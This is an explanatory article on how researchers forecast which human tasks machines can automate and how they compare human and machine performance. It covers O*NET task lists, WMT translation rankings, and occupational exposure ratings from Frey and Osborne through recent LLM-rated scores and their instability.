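# Forecasting which human tasks machines can do, and measuring people and machines on the same scale

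## What is an automatable task, and what is a human baseline?

Forecasting automation means estimating which human tasks machines can do now or will be able to do by some later date. Governments and firms want these estimates to plan training, hiring and investment, and AI researchers want them to measure how fast their field is moving. The estimates also depend on measuring people. Anyone who claims that a machine translates or writes software as well as a person needs data on how well people do on the same material, and such data are often limited.

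### Tasks, occupations and jobs

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a translated contract or a repaired pump. An occupation is a named bundle of tasks. A job is narrower than an occupation. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, follows the International Labour Organization in defining a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or is meant to perform, for an employer or in self-employment.

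Much of the research on automation draws its tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET has data on 923 occupations, which together cover more than 55,000 kinds of job. It breaks the occupations down into more than 19,000 task statements. Interpreters and translators are a convenient example, because computer scientists have worked on machine translation for decades and compared its output with human translations.

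O*NET's *Interpreters and Translators* lists 17 tasks, each with an importance score out of 100. Following the ethical codes that protect confidentiality scores highest, at 97. Translating messages aloud or in hand signs, while the speaker talks or in the pauses, scores 93. Compiling terminology scores 86, resolving conflicts over the meaning of words or behaviour 83, and proofreading translated material 73. Guiding tourists and settling fees with clients score lowest, at 63 each.

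Confidentiality, the item with the highest score, is hardly a task in the sense just given, because it has no product that a grader could mark. It is a condition on how the interpreter does everything else, and a machine would have to meet it too.

Written translation, which most outsiders would think of first, scores only 68 out of 100 for importance, and O*NET classes it as "supplemental". According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant to their work and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. A 3.0 converts to 50 out of 100, so written translation meets the importance threshold and must have missed the relevance threshold. Evidently many people in this occupation do not translate documents. The job titles O*NET collects are consistent with this, since they include court interpreter, medical interpreter and sign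 language interpreter as well as Spanish translator. A machine that translated every written document perfectly would leave most of a sign language interpreter's work unchanged.

So no single person does all 17 tasks, and the list is a composite of many jobs. It also goes out of date. In release 31.0, O*NET updated the task ratings of 205 occupations and added or revised "emerging tasks" for 49. But the 17 statements for interpreters and translators are the same in the March 2026 version as in the November 2024 one, and none of them mentions correcting the output of translation software, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as part of a translator's ordinary work.

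### Four claims about one task

Take the task of rewriting a document in another language. People who say that AI "is automating" it may mean any of four things.

A task is automatable if a machine could do it to a stated standard without human help, whether or not anyone uses the machine. The standard has to be part of the claim because translations of a restaurant menu and a patient's consent form need different standards. Researchers often rate a looser property called exposure, which is how far AI could affect a task, including by helping workers do it. For example, a translation task is exposed if a translator can finish it in half the usual time by correcting a machine's draft, even though a person still does part of the task.

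People who call a task automatable may mean that a machine does it at lower cost, including the cost of checking its work. Suppose that a translator needs an hour for a page and that software produces a draft for a few cents. If an expert then has to spend fifty-five minutes checking the draft, the client saves almost nothing, but if five minutes is enough, the client saves most of the expense. The draft could be equally good in both cases, but the consequences of a missed mistake differ. In O*NET's survey of this occupation, 51% of respondents said that an error not readily corrected would usually have extremely serious results.

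When people say a task is automated, they may mean that people are using a machine for it, which is adoption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* states that nearly all translators use software. Some programs retrieve sentences the translator has handled before, and others generate a whole draft for the translator to review, which is called post-editing. Yet 43% of O*NET's respondents called their job "not at all automated" and another 35% called it "slightly automated". The two reports are compatible because the Bureau's statement covers only translators, while O*NET groups them with interpreters, who work largely face to face. Adoption can also come before automatability. For example, a tourist may use a phone to read a menu and accept a translation that is too poor to publish.

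Or they may mean that workers are losing their jobs to it. This last claim is hard to establish from the employment figures. Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, reported that the Bureau counted 68,200 interpreters and translators in 2016 and projected 80,300 by 2026. The count rose to about 78,300 in 2023, as Slator later reported, but the Bureau's figure for 2025 is 73,900. Self-employed people made up 32% of the total in 2023 and 28% in 2025, so on these rounded shares they account for nearly all of the fall of 4,400. Freelance translators losing work to software would explain that pattern, but a poor market for freelancers or a change in the Bureau's estimates would explain it equally well. The count also does not separate translators from interpreters. The Bureau expects slow growth, to 75,400 by 2035.

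None of the four claims implies the next, and the last can be true without the first. If software lets each translator handle twice as many pages and clients order no more pages than before, half the translators can do the work, even though no machine does the task alone. If lower prices bring in enough new orders, employment does not fall.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on the same items as a machine, under stated conditions. The conditions include who the people were, how much time they had, which tools they could use, and how graders scored them.

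A translation system that makes at least one error in 40% of a test's segments (sentences or short passages) would seem poor without a human figure for comparison. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected such figures from WMT, a conference that runs a yearly machine translation competition. In the 2022 English-to-Russian round, annotators found at least one error in 40.5% of the segments of the human translation, which still ranked first among the 16 entries.

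The competition supplies such figures because its annotators mark errors in the human translation as though it came from another competing system. For decades, researchers instead scored machine translations by their similarity to a human "reference" translation, so no machine could score higher than the human. When the same annotators grade both, a machine can score higher, and recently some have. Kim and colleagues found that the human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three pairs in 2024. In 2024 it ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, while the two human references from English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

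Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than saying that machines translate better than people, because a reference is whatever one translator or agency delivered, and its quality varies a great deal. In 2023, a year before the general change, the Chinese-to-English reference ranked twelfth of 16 and had errors in 87% of its segments. A better translator might have ranked higher. Error rates can't be compared between rounds because the annotators, guidelines and kinds of text differ, so Kim and colleagues compare ranks only within a round. The test material also keeps changing. Kocmi (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describes a test that supplied source texts as whole documents of several paragraphs, where consistent terms and tone presumably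 matter more.

These results seem to conflict with the view of the Bureau of Labor Statistics that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, and that many of the jobs are therefore hard to automate fully. The graded comparison is better evidence about translating test passages in the 2024 language pairs, since the Bureau cites no measurement. But the Bureau is describing whole jobs, which include tasks the competition does not test, such as adapting websites and marketing material to another culture and working with authors on book translations.

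### How experts ranked the two problems

Forecasting which tasks machines can do and collecting human data to compare with machine data are consecutive items in an early list of open questions for the field. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, drew up the list using the Delphi technique, in which organisers question experts, send them a summary of everyone's answers and then question them again. They invited 32 people, mostly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered four open questions, including what researchers in this area should prioritise. The organisers merged the answers into a list, and 12 of the 15 then scored its items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. Many of them used the option to skip items.

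| Question | Importance: mean (standard deviation, responses) | Feasibility: mean (standard deviation, responses) |
|---|---|---|
| How to forecast the automatability of different human tasks | 4.12 (0.83, 8) | 3.36 (0.73, 8) |
| How to collect data on human performance that compare easily with machine performance | 3.52 (1.0, 9) | 4.15 (0.99, 8) |
| Mean over all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The second question came with an example, "next word prediction log loss". Log loss scores a prediction by how much probability the predictor gave to the word that actually came next, and lower scores are better. People and language models can both take this test, so it is an obvious candidate for a common scale.

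Respondents rated forecasting automatability as the more important problem and gathering human data as the easier one, but eight or nine answers are too few to support either conclusion strongly. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent samples, the gap in importance is about 1.4 standard errors and the gap in feasibility about 1.8, both short of the two or so that statisticians usually require. The respondents also weren't a random sample. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that self-selection affected the results, and they note that five of the fifteen had published nothing on the subject, though all five had helped develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets.

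Wording mattered too. In a separate list of methods, the experts rated "aggregating into metrics for human comparison" 4.20 for importance, the third-highest score on that list, though only five of them rated it. Collecting comparable human data, a closely related idea, scored 3.52. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between the aggregation method and another low-scoring question, and acknowledged that semantics may have hidden some important topics.

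They gave more attention to automatability than to the collection of human data. Both questions fell in a cluster of six that they labelled "miscellaneous". They chose automatability for discussion, wrote that the data-based methods in use "only scratch the surface", and asked for more datasets and for models that allow for sudden jumps in narrow domains. They said they would comment briefly on the four questions they had not chosen, but they covered only three and left out the collection of human data. They mention it in one sentence of an appendix, as something possibly worth pursuing given the experts' consensus that it was feasible. The word "consensus" overstates the agreement, since the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.99 on a five-point scale.

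The paper also notes that a model's log loss may improve steadily as its developers add computing power, but nobody has a good understanding of what a given loss implies for future tasks or how it relates to human performance. It adds that the meaning of "human-level" can shift over time, because benchmarks often poorly represent what people do in complex tasks.

### Ways of answering

The easiest way to estimate whether tasks can be automated is to rate written descriptions of them. A rater reads a statement such as "Proofread, edit, and revise translated materials" and judges whether a machine could do the task or speed it up. Raters can cover all of O*NET this way, but they judge only a description of the work, which leaves out the required standard, the client and the consequences of a mistake.

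Another way is to ask forecasters for a date or a probability. For example, they might be asked by what year a machine will translate a novel so well that professional editors prefer its version to a published translation. Forecasters can consider trends that no task description mentions. Their answer can be checked only when the year arrives, and only if the question specified in advance which novel, which editors and what counts as preferring.

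The remaining method is to give the same work to machines and people and grade both. It is the only method that yields a human baseline, but it costs far more per task because somebody has to prepare the assignments, pay professionals to do them and find competent graders. For example, Kim and colleagues' figures are based on nine annotated sets of translations from three years of competition, and they apply to one of the 17 tasks that O*NET lists for one of its 923 occupations.

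## How are tasks rated for automatability?

Since 2013, researchers have rated nearly every occupation in O*NET several times, and some of their rankings hardly correlate. The rankings differ partly because researchers disagreed about what machines can do, and partly because they asked different questions. Some asked whether a machine could replace the worker, some whether it could speed the worker up, and some only whether any AI research relates to the work.

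### Labelling whole occupations

The best-known estimate, from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), is that 47% of US employment is at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Frey and Osborne rated the risk of replacement for whole occupations, not separate tasks.

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET's 2010 release and condensed it to 702 occupations to match it to official employment figures. They and a group of machine learning researchers then read the task lists of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation by hand, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They chose the 70 whose labels they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They also tried to allow for tasks being simplified, as when prefabrication moves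 building work from an irregular site into a factory.

To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they needed measurements that existed for all 702. They argued that automation faced three "bottlenecks": handling objects in unstructured places, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence. They used nine O*NET variables to measure these. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces represented handling objects. Originality and fine arts represented creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. Most of these variables have a scale with concrete examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

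Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples and gives each new case a probability. The model computes a score *f* from the nine variables and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. They modelled *f* as a Gaussian process, which gives similar scores to occupations with similar profiles and lets the effect of one variable depend on the others.

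Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. It averaged 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. They reasonably take this as evidence that the labelling was systematic, but a consistent mistake in the labels would pass the same test. If the labellers had been wrong to think that creative work resists automation, the classifier would have learned that error and applied it to all 702 occupations.

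The last step was to add up employment in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. These high-risk occupations accounted for 47% of employment, with 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The 702 occupations employed about 138 million people, so the high-risk group held roughly 65 million jobs. The 47% includes every worker in an occupation at 0.71 but none in an occupation at 0.69, so it is not an average probability or an expected number of lost jobs.

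Frey and Osborne write that high-risk occupations are automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", which from 2013 means by some point between 2023 and 2033. That range does not come from their calculation, since the labelling question concerned existing equipment and the classifier has no variable for time. They suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, because the occupations with the fewest bottlenecks should be automated first. They say they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear.

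### Asking workers what they do

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used the same probabilities and estimated 9% for the United States. They objected to giving everyone in an occupation the same probability, because one bookkeeper may work mostly on ledgers and another mostly with clients. They therefore used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills in which individual workers report the tasks they do.

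The survey records only broad occupational groups, so each American in it matched several of Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. Arntz and colleagues initially kept all of these candidate probabilities. They regressed them on the workers' tasks and other characteristics, including education, income and firm size, to predict a probability for each worker. Then they gave more weight to the candidates closest to the prediction and reran the regression, repeating both steps until the weights settled. They applied the resulting equation to workers in the other countries. The average share of workers with a predicted probability of 70% or more across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany.

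Arntz and colleagues attribute the gap to hard-to-automate tasks within occupations that look easy to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% probability, but only 4% of them do their job with neither.

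These examples show that occupations involve many kinds of work that their titles don't indicate. This work doesn't necessarily protect a job from automation, because a machine can make some of it unnecessary without having to do it. For example, shop assistants talk to customers partly because customers have to pay somebody, and a self-service till removes the need for that conversation.

Some of the fall from 47% to 9% may also come from the regression itself, because regression predictions usually lie closer to the average than the values they predict. Suppose two workers have original probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the regression predicts 0.65 and 0.35. The average is still 0.5, but the share above 0.7 has dropped from half to zero. When Arntz and colleagues assigned the occupational probabilities directly to the Americans in the survey, most had a very high or very low value. After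 the regression, both peaks in the distribution were closer to the middle. Real differences between workers would cause this shift, but so would imperfect predictions.

Arntz and colleagues reached their 9% by redistributing the Oxford judgements of what machines can do among workers, without collecting new ones. Their figure therefore also measures replacement and has the same imprecise date. A later OECD paper, summarised in the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), evaluated tasks within jobs in 32 countries. It put 14% of jobs at or above the 70% line and described another 32% as "quite" vulnerable.

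Germany's Federal Employment Agency rates replacement by machines more directly through the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from its research institute that covers about 4,000 occupations. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes the score as the share of an occupation's core tasks that a computer or computer-controlled machine could do fully automatically. The score is based on current technology and isn't a forecast for a future date. In November 2024, tax clerks scored 100%, certified tax assistants 80%, tax advisers 62% and auditors 57%.

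A score of 100% for tax clerks is reasonable if their work consists of the core activities that Brüll and colleagues list: bookkeeping, payroll, VAT filing and keeping records. Firms had software for all four before chatbots. But a clerk may also spend an afternoon on the phone with a client about missing receipts, which is not on the list. Arntz and colleagues would have counted that conversation, but the Job-Futuromat apparently does not. Two careful replacement ratings of the same clerk can therefore differ because their task lists are written differently.

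### Suitability, abilities and patents

Between 2018 and 2021, economists published ratings that used a looser criterion than replacement. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes them and compares them with earlier and later ratings.

In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock studied which work suits machine learning. They had workers on a crowdsourcing site score 2,069 of O*NET's "detailed work activities", short descriptions shared by many occupations, against 23 equally weighted criteria. These included whether a machine can read the inputs and outputs, whether the work is routine, whether data are plentiful, and how much is at stake (low-stakes work counted as more suitable). The researchers then linked the activities to 18,939 tasks and averaged the scores for each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5.

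The occupations' scores were very close together, ranging from 2.83 to 3.91 with a mean of 3.46 and a standard deviation of only 0.11, so a small change in a few answers could move an occupation a long way up or down the ranking. The choice of task weights makes little difference. The original scores weighted tasks by importance and covered 659 occupations because O*NET lacked importance ratings for the rest. Steele and Cruz repeated the calculation with equal weights, which let them cover all 923 occupations, and found a correlation of 0.986 with the original scores. The rating measures suitability for a technology, but it doesn't distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them, and it doesn't include a date.

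Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) rated human abilities instead of tasks. They chose ten fast-moving applications of AI, such as reading comprehension, image recognition, translation and strategy games. They asked 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, 200 for each application, whether the application could be used for each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average rating of its abilities, weighted by how important and prevalent each ability is in the work. If respondents strongly link translation software to written comprehension, every occupation that needs written comprehension scores higher, even if its workers don't translate.

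The exposure scores of 774 occupations are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and range from −2.67 to 1.53. A score of 0 therefore means average exposure, not zero exposure, and no score corresponds to a share of an occupation's work. The scores measure how closely occupations relate to AI and don't predict when machines could do the work.

Webb (2020) scored occupations by comparing their tasks with the titles of AI patents, without using raters. He extracted verb-object pairs from the patent titles and from about 18,000 O*NET tasks, then matched them, grouping nouns by meaning so that different words for similar things would count. For example, a hypothetical patent on a "method for detecting leaks in pipes" gives the pair "detect leak", which matches the work of anyone who inspects pipes for leaks. An occupation's score is the average frequency of its tasks' pairs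 among the patents, weighted by how often workers do each task and how important it is. Scores had a mean of 0.42 and a maximum of 1.49.

A match means only that inventors have patented something related to similar work. The patent may describe a device that works badly or that nobody sells. Steele and Cruz add that inventors tend to patent hardware, while many products built on language models are hard to patent, so the method probably understates what chatbots can do. Webb's score also measures relatedness, and although patents have filing dates, the score does not indicate when a machine will be able to do a task.

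### Halving the time

*GPTs are GPTs* (Rock, Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) rated tasks by their exposure to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It counted a task as exposed if access to a model would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Other researchers usually cite the paper under Tyna Eloundou's name, and many reuse its scores.

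Raters, who included both people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave each O*NET task one of three labels. E0 means no exposure, because a model would save too little time or make the result worse. E1 means that a language model alone, used through an ordinary chat window, would halve the time the task takes. E2 means that the model alone would not be enough, but software built around it could halve the time, for instance by connecting it to a company's records. The raters judged written descriptions of the tasks, whereas workers in some later studies have graded a model's actual attempts.

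The paper converts the labels into an occupation's score in several ways, which Steele and Cruz call α, β and γ. The α score counts only the E1 tasks. The β score, which Rock and colleagues prefer, counts each E1 task fully and each E2 task as half. The γ score counts both kinds of task fully. An invented occupation, an archive assistant with five equally weighted tasks, shows how the choice affects the score.

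| Task | Label | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write replies to enquiries from family historians | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find the right boxes for a reader's order in the catalogue | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compile monthly visitor figures from the booking system | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Match copying requests to payment records | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Carry boxes between the store and the reading room | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
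| Occupation's exposure | | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The score quadruples from α to γ, even though every label stays the same, because γ gives more credit for software that may not exist yet. Different sets of labels can also produce the same score. An occupation with five E2 tasks would score 50% under β too, but 0% under α and 100% under γ.

A job can score 80% even if the technology saves much less than 80% of the working time. If the five tasks take equal time and the four exposed ones now take half as long, the assistant saves 40% of the week and still does some part of every task. The score also depends on weighting the tasks equally. If carrying boxes fills half the week and the other four tasks share the rest equally, weighting by time lowers the β score from 50% to about 31%. Steele and Cruz report that task weights made little difference to the overall results, but the weights can make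 a large difference for a single occupation.

Rock and colleagues found that around 80% of the US workforce could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The archive assistant passes the 10% threshold under all three weightings, but falls short of the 50% threshold under α, just reaches it under β and passes it easily under γ. Interpreting the 19% figure therefore requires knowing which weighting produced it.

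*GPTs are GPTs* does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, but its rule is based on how long a worker would take, so its scores are most naturally read as measuring help. Steele and Cruz also describe a fourth score, which concerns replacement. GPT-4 rated how completely a language model could automate each task, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average across occupations was 0.32, and the highest was 0.84.

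Across tasks, the automation score has a correlation of about 0.94 with β, which is surprisingly high for two different questions. The tasks whose completion time a model can halve may really be the ones it can take over. Or raters who read only a one-line description may be unable to tell the two questions apart, and may answer both from a general impression of how much the task resembles office work.

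The ratings reflect the technology available at one time and do not predict when it will be adopted. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes them as measuring what was technically feasible with a language model in early 2023. The rubric referred to models like those publicly available in ChatGPT, which at the time of the rating included the GPT-3.5 family but not GPT-4. However, the researchers had seen GPT-4 and say that it strongly motivated them. The E2 label allows for future developments, but only for software that someone could build, and it does not include an estimate of when.

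### Ratings since 2025

*The OECD AI exposure measure* compares capabilities, as Felten, Raj and Seamans did, but it estimates a distance instead of counting links. It uses OECD indicators of current AI capability in nine cognitive, social and physical domains, and compares these levels with what each occupation requires. This distance is called the "AI Capability Gap". A small gap means that current systems come close to the occupation's requirements, so its potential exposure is high. Gaps are smallest for routine information processing and administrative work and largest for work that needs judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions.

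The OECD presents the measure as forward-looking, over the next 5 to 10 years, but calculates the gap from present capabilities. Forecasting a date would require knowing how fast each gap is closing. A small gap might lead to better tools for workers or to fewer workers, and the OECD notes that the effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how firms reorganise. I would therefore class the measure as one of how close machines are to being able to do the work, rather than of whether they will replace or assist workers.

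In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tries to rate tasks without relying on what machines can do now. He starts from Moravec's paradox, which is that things people find hard, such as mathematics, are often easy for machines, while things nearly everyone can do, such as handling objects, are hard for them. One explanation is that evolution had a long time to perfect movement and perception but very little time for mathematics. Skills that evolved late should then vary more from person to person, so Schaal uses variation in human performance as a sign that a task is automatable. He also considers how much training data exists, how much of the work depends on tacit knowledge that people can't put into words, and how far the brain's methods still outperform those of neural networks.

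Three language models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each factor. Schaal averaged the scores across models and factors to get an index for each occupation, giving core tasks double weight. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, and riggers and power-line repairers near the bottom. The index correlates at 0.72 with Rock and colleagues' scores, which Schaal takes as support for using language models as raters.

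The same correlation counts against his claim to measure "fundamental automatability rather than current capabilities", since his scores agree rather closely with a rating of what models could do in 2023. Two of his factors also change over time, because companies collect new data and engineers improve neural networks. Tacit knowledge is another problem, because his formula adds it with the same sign as the other factors although it correlates negatively with them. The paper also describes the relationship between tacit knowledge and wages as positive in one place and negative in another. The index rates a task's potential for replacement and deliberately gives no date.

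In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) make forecasts for each year from 2025 to 2030. They want to measure how far AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person in between, will replace whole workflows. For each task, they multiply its weight in the occupation, an AI capability score, a factor for how much of the workflow an agent can cover, and the level of adoption in the region. They predict that 93.2% of the 236 occupations they studied will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

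The adoption level follows an S-shaped curve, L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the speed and t₀ the year of fastest growth. Gupta and Kumar chose these values with reference to surveys and regional data but did not estimate them statistically. For the Bay Area they used a ceiling of 0.92, a speed of 0.85 and a midpoint in early 2024. Adoption then rises from about 0.60 in 2025 to about 0.91 in 2030, which raises every occupation's score by about half. This assumed rise alone moves an occupation that scores 0.24 in 2025 past the moderate-risk line of 0.35 by 2030, even if AI gets no better at any of its tasks.

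### How far the ratings agree

Steele and Cruz built their own rating from 1.9 million queries that people sent to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of August 2025. Anthropic had sorted the queries by O*NET task. No queries matched 15,229 of the 17,659 tasks. Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could do 5% of each of these, and between 50% and 80% of each task with queries, depending on how many it had. They lowered the figure to 40% for 223 tasks, mostly teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, where people used Claude for help much more than they handed the work over to it. They intend the result to represent the share of a job that AI could automate now or in the near future, but the percentages are their own assumptions.

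They averaged this with a similar score from ChatGPT usage, for which they had only 41 broad categories of activity, and got a mean exposure of 23.6%. That number is probably too high. They assumed that AI could do at most 30% of the work in any category, so a weighted average across categories can't exceed 30%, yet they report a mean ChatGPT score of 32.7% across occupations. Their description suggests that they divided each occupation's weighted total by 41, the number of categories, although the importance weights add up to 100. Dividing by 100 would give a mean ChatGPT score of about 13% and a combined mean of about 14%. The order of the occupations would hardly change, because their ChatGPT scores differ so little.

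The comparison with earlier ratings depends on that order, so it still holds after the correction. Steele and Cruz list the occupations that rank first under each method and plot exposure against median salary.

| Rating | Two most exposed occupations | As salaries rise, exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter | Falls |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Mechanical drafter, mortician | Stays level |
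| Webb | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician | Rises |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner | Rises most steeply |
| Rock and colleagues (automation score) | Telephone operator, telemarketer | Rises |
| Steele and Cruz | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst | Rises |

The ratings by Frey and Osborne, by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors and by Webb agree very little with one another or with later ones. Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and those of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Ratings agree more closely where researchers asked similar questions or shared data. The scores of Felten and his co-authors match those of Rock and colleagues fairly well, even though the first group had crowd workers rate 52 abilities and the second had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks. Both groups asked what AI could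 in theory do with language and similar material.

The salary column matters most for policy. On Frey and Osborne's rating, automation threatens mainly low-paid workers, while on most later ratings it reaches well-paid workers first. Part of this difference comes from a change in technology, since Frey and Osborne wrote before language models could draft a report. But their method would have rated well-paid work as harder to automate in any case, because they treated originality, persuasion and negotiation as barriers to automation, and well-paid jobs tend to need all three.

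Because the ratings disagree, Steele and Cruz average five of them for people choosing a career, leaving out Frey and Osborne's as the most anomalous. Averaging reduces random error when several measurements are of the same quantity, but these ratings measure different things, including the share of tasks that GPT-4 rated as automatable by a model and the frequency of certain phrases in patents. A wastewater treatment operator, who comes first on Webb's list, would get a middling average if the language-model ratings were low. It would be more useful to tell the operator that inventors are working on plant equipment and that a chatbot is unlikely to do much of the job.

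## Do the ratings match what happened?

To find out which of the rankings, if any, is right, researchers have to compare them with outside evidence, such as what people use AI for and which jobs have shrunk, and not only with one another. The ratings also need to be consistent from one rater to another, because otherwise there is no definite score to check.

### The same rubric with different raters

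Most studies of AI and employment rely on Rock and colleagues' ratings of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and they usually use the ratings that GPT-4 produced. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and O*NET tasks to three newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, a 3.6-fold difference. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels. Even those figures overstate the models' consistency, because raters often agree by chance when one label is common. Two raters who each labeled a random 60% of tasks E0 (no exposure) and split the rest equally between E1 and E2 would still agree on 44% of all tasks.

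The models differed even more over how many occupations are highly exposed. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, Northwestern, gives 3% under one model and 51% under another. This range is easy to confuse with the 14% to 51% range for average exposure, because both end at 51%. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin herself gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The working paper's abstract supports the university's version, since it describes the 3.6-fold difference between 14% and 51% as a difference in average exposure.

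In the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, for example, GPT-4 put economists' exposure at 10%, GPT-5 at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. Part of the rise may reflect real progress, since newer models were trained on data about newer systems. But Gemini, which is also newer than GPT-4, gave the lowest average score. Claude gave high scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The task statements are consistent with both ratings. A chatbot can draft a supervisor's rota in seconds, but the rater still has to decide whether that halves the time supervision takes.

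Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in the same employment analysis, which compares changes in more exposed occupations with changes in less exposed ones. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model's scores were used. For counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's. Yin's article for IZA describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains. That overstates the result, because an insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect.

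A more specific rubric can produce much closer agreement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rated how feasible it would be to train a model on each task by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a reward signal strengthens whatever works. Their raters scored eight features from 1 to 10, such as whether anyone can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. Across occupations, the scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash correlated at about 0.97 with those from two other recent models. Some of this agreement was easy to reach because the raters first gave zero to every task that needs a body, such as washing dishes, and few raters will disagree about those. Such tasks made up 43.9% of the total. Even so, the three models' average scores ranged from 29 to 33 out of 100, a far smaller spread than Yin and colleagues found.

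Another remedy is to use more raters. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) describes a study that averaged eight models' scores because the models disagreed on absolute levels. This helps only if the models are answering the same question, as with an average of rival ratings. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, wants raters to consult outside evidence of what current systems can do and researchers to repeat the ratings periodically. Yin and colleagues object that the whole approach is circular because the technology being studied is also the measuring instrument. They add that rerunning an old rubric with a new model biases the new scores relative to the old ones, so a rise between two editions doesn't by itself show that AI has improved.

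### AI or brainwork?

Raters who agree may still be measuring something other than AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most cited scores mostly measure how much cognitive work an occupation involves. These are the GPT-4 version of Rock and colleagues' score and the score Felten, Raj and Seamans derived from the abilities each occupation needs.

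Rai compared the Felten and GPT-4 scores with indices of cognitive and manual ability across 773 occupations. The Felten score correlated at 0.85 with the cognitive index and −0.91 with the manual one. The GPT-4 score correlated at 0.70 and −0.83. The separate questions behind the Felten score added little, because a single factor accounted for about 88% of the variation among its AI applications. Questions about translation and image recognition, for example, ranked the occupations in nearly the same order.

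He then looked at pay. Occupations with higher scores on either measure pay more, but when Rai compared occupations that need similar amounts of thinking, the more exposed ones tended to pay less. It made little difference when he controlled for how routine the work is.

The results for Webb's score, which matches tasks with patent titles, were different. It had almost no correlation with the other two scores and only a weak one, 0.13, with cognitive content, and its modest association with pay did not reverse. Its weak correlation with cognitive content doesn't make it a better measure of AI, since a list of random numbers would be just as independent of cognitive content. Rai says he has not tested whether Webb's score is valid.

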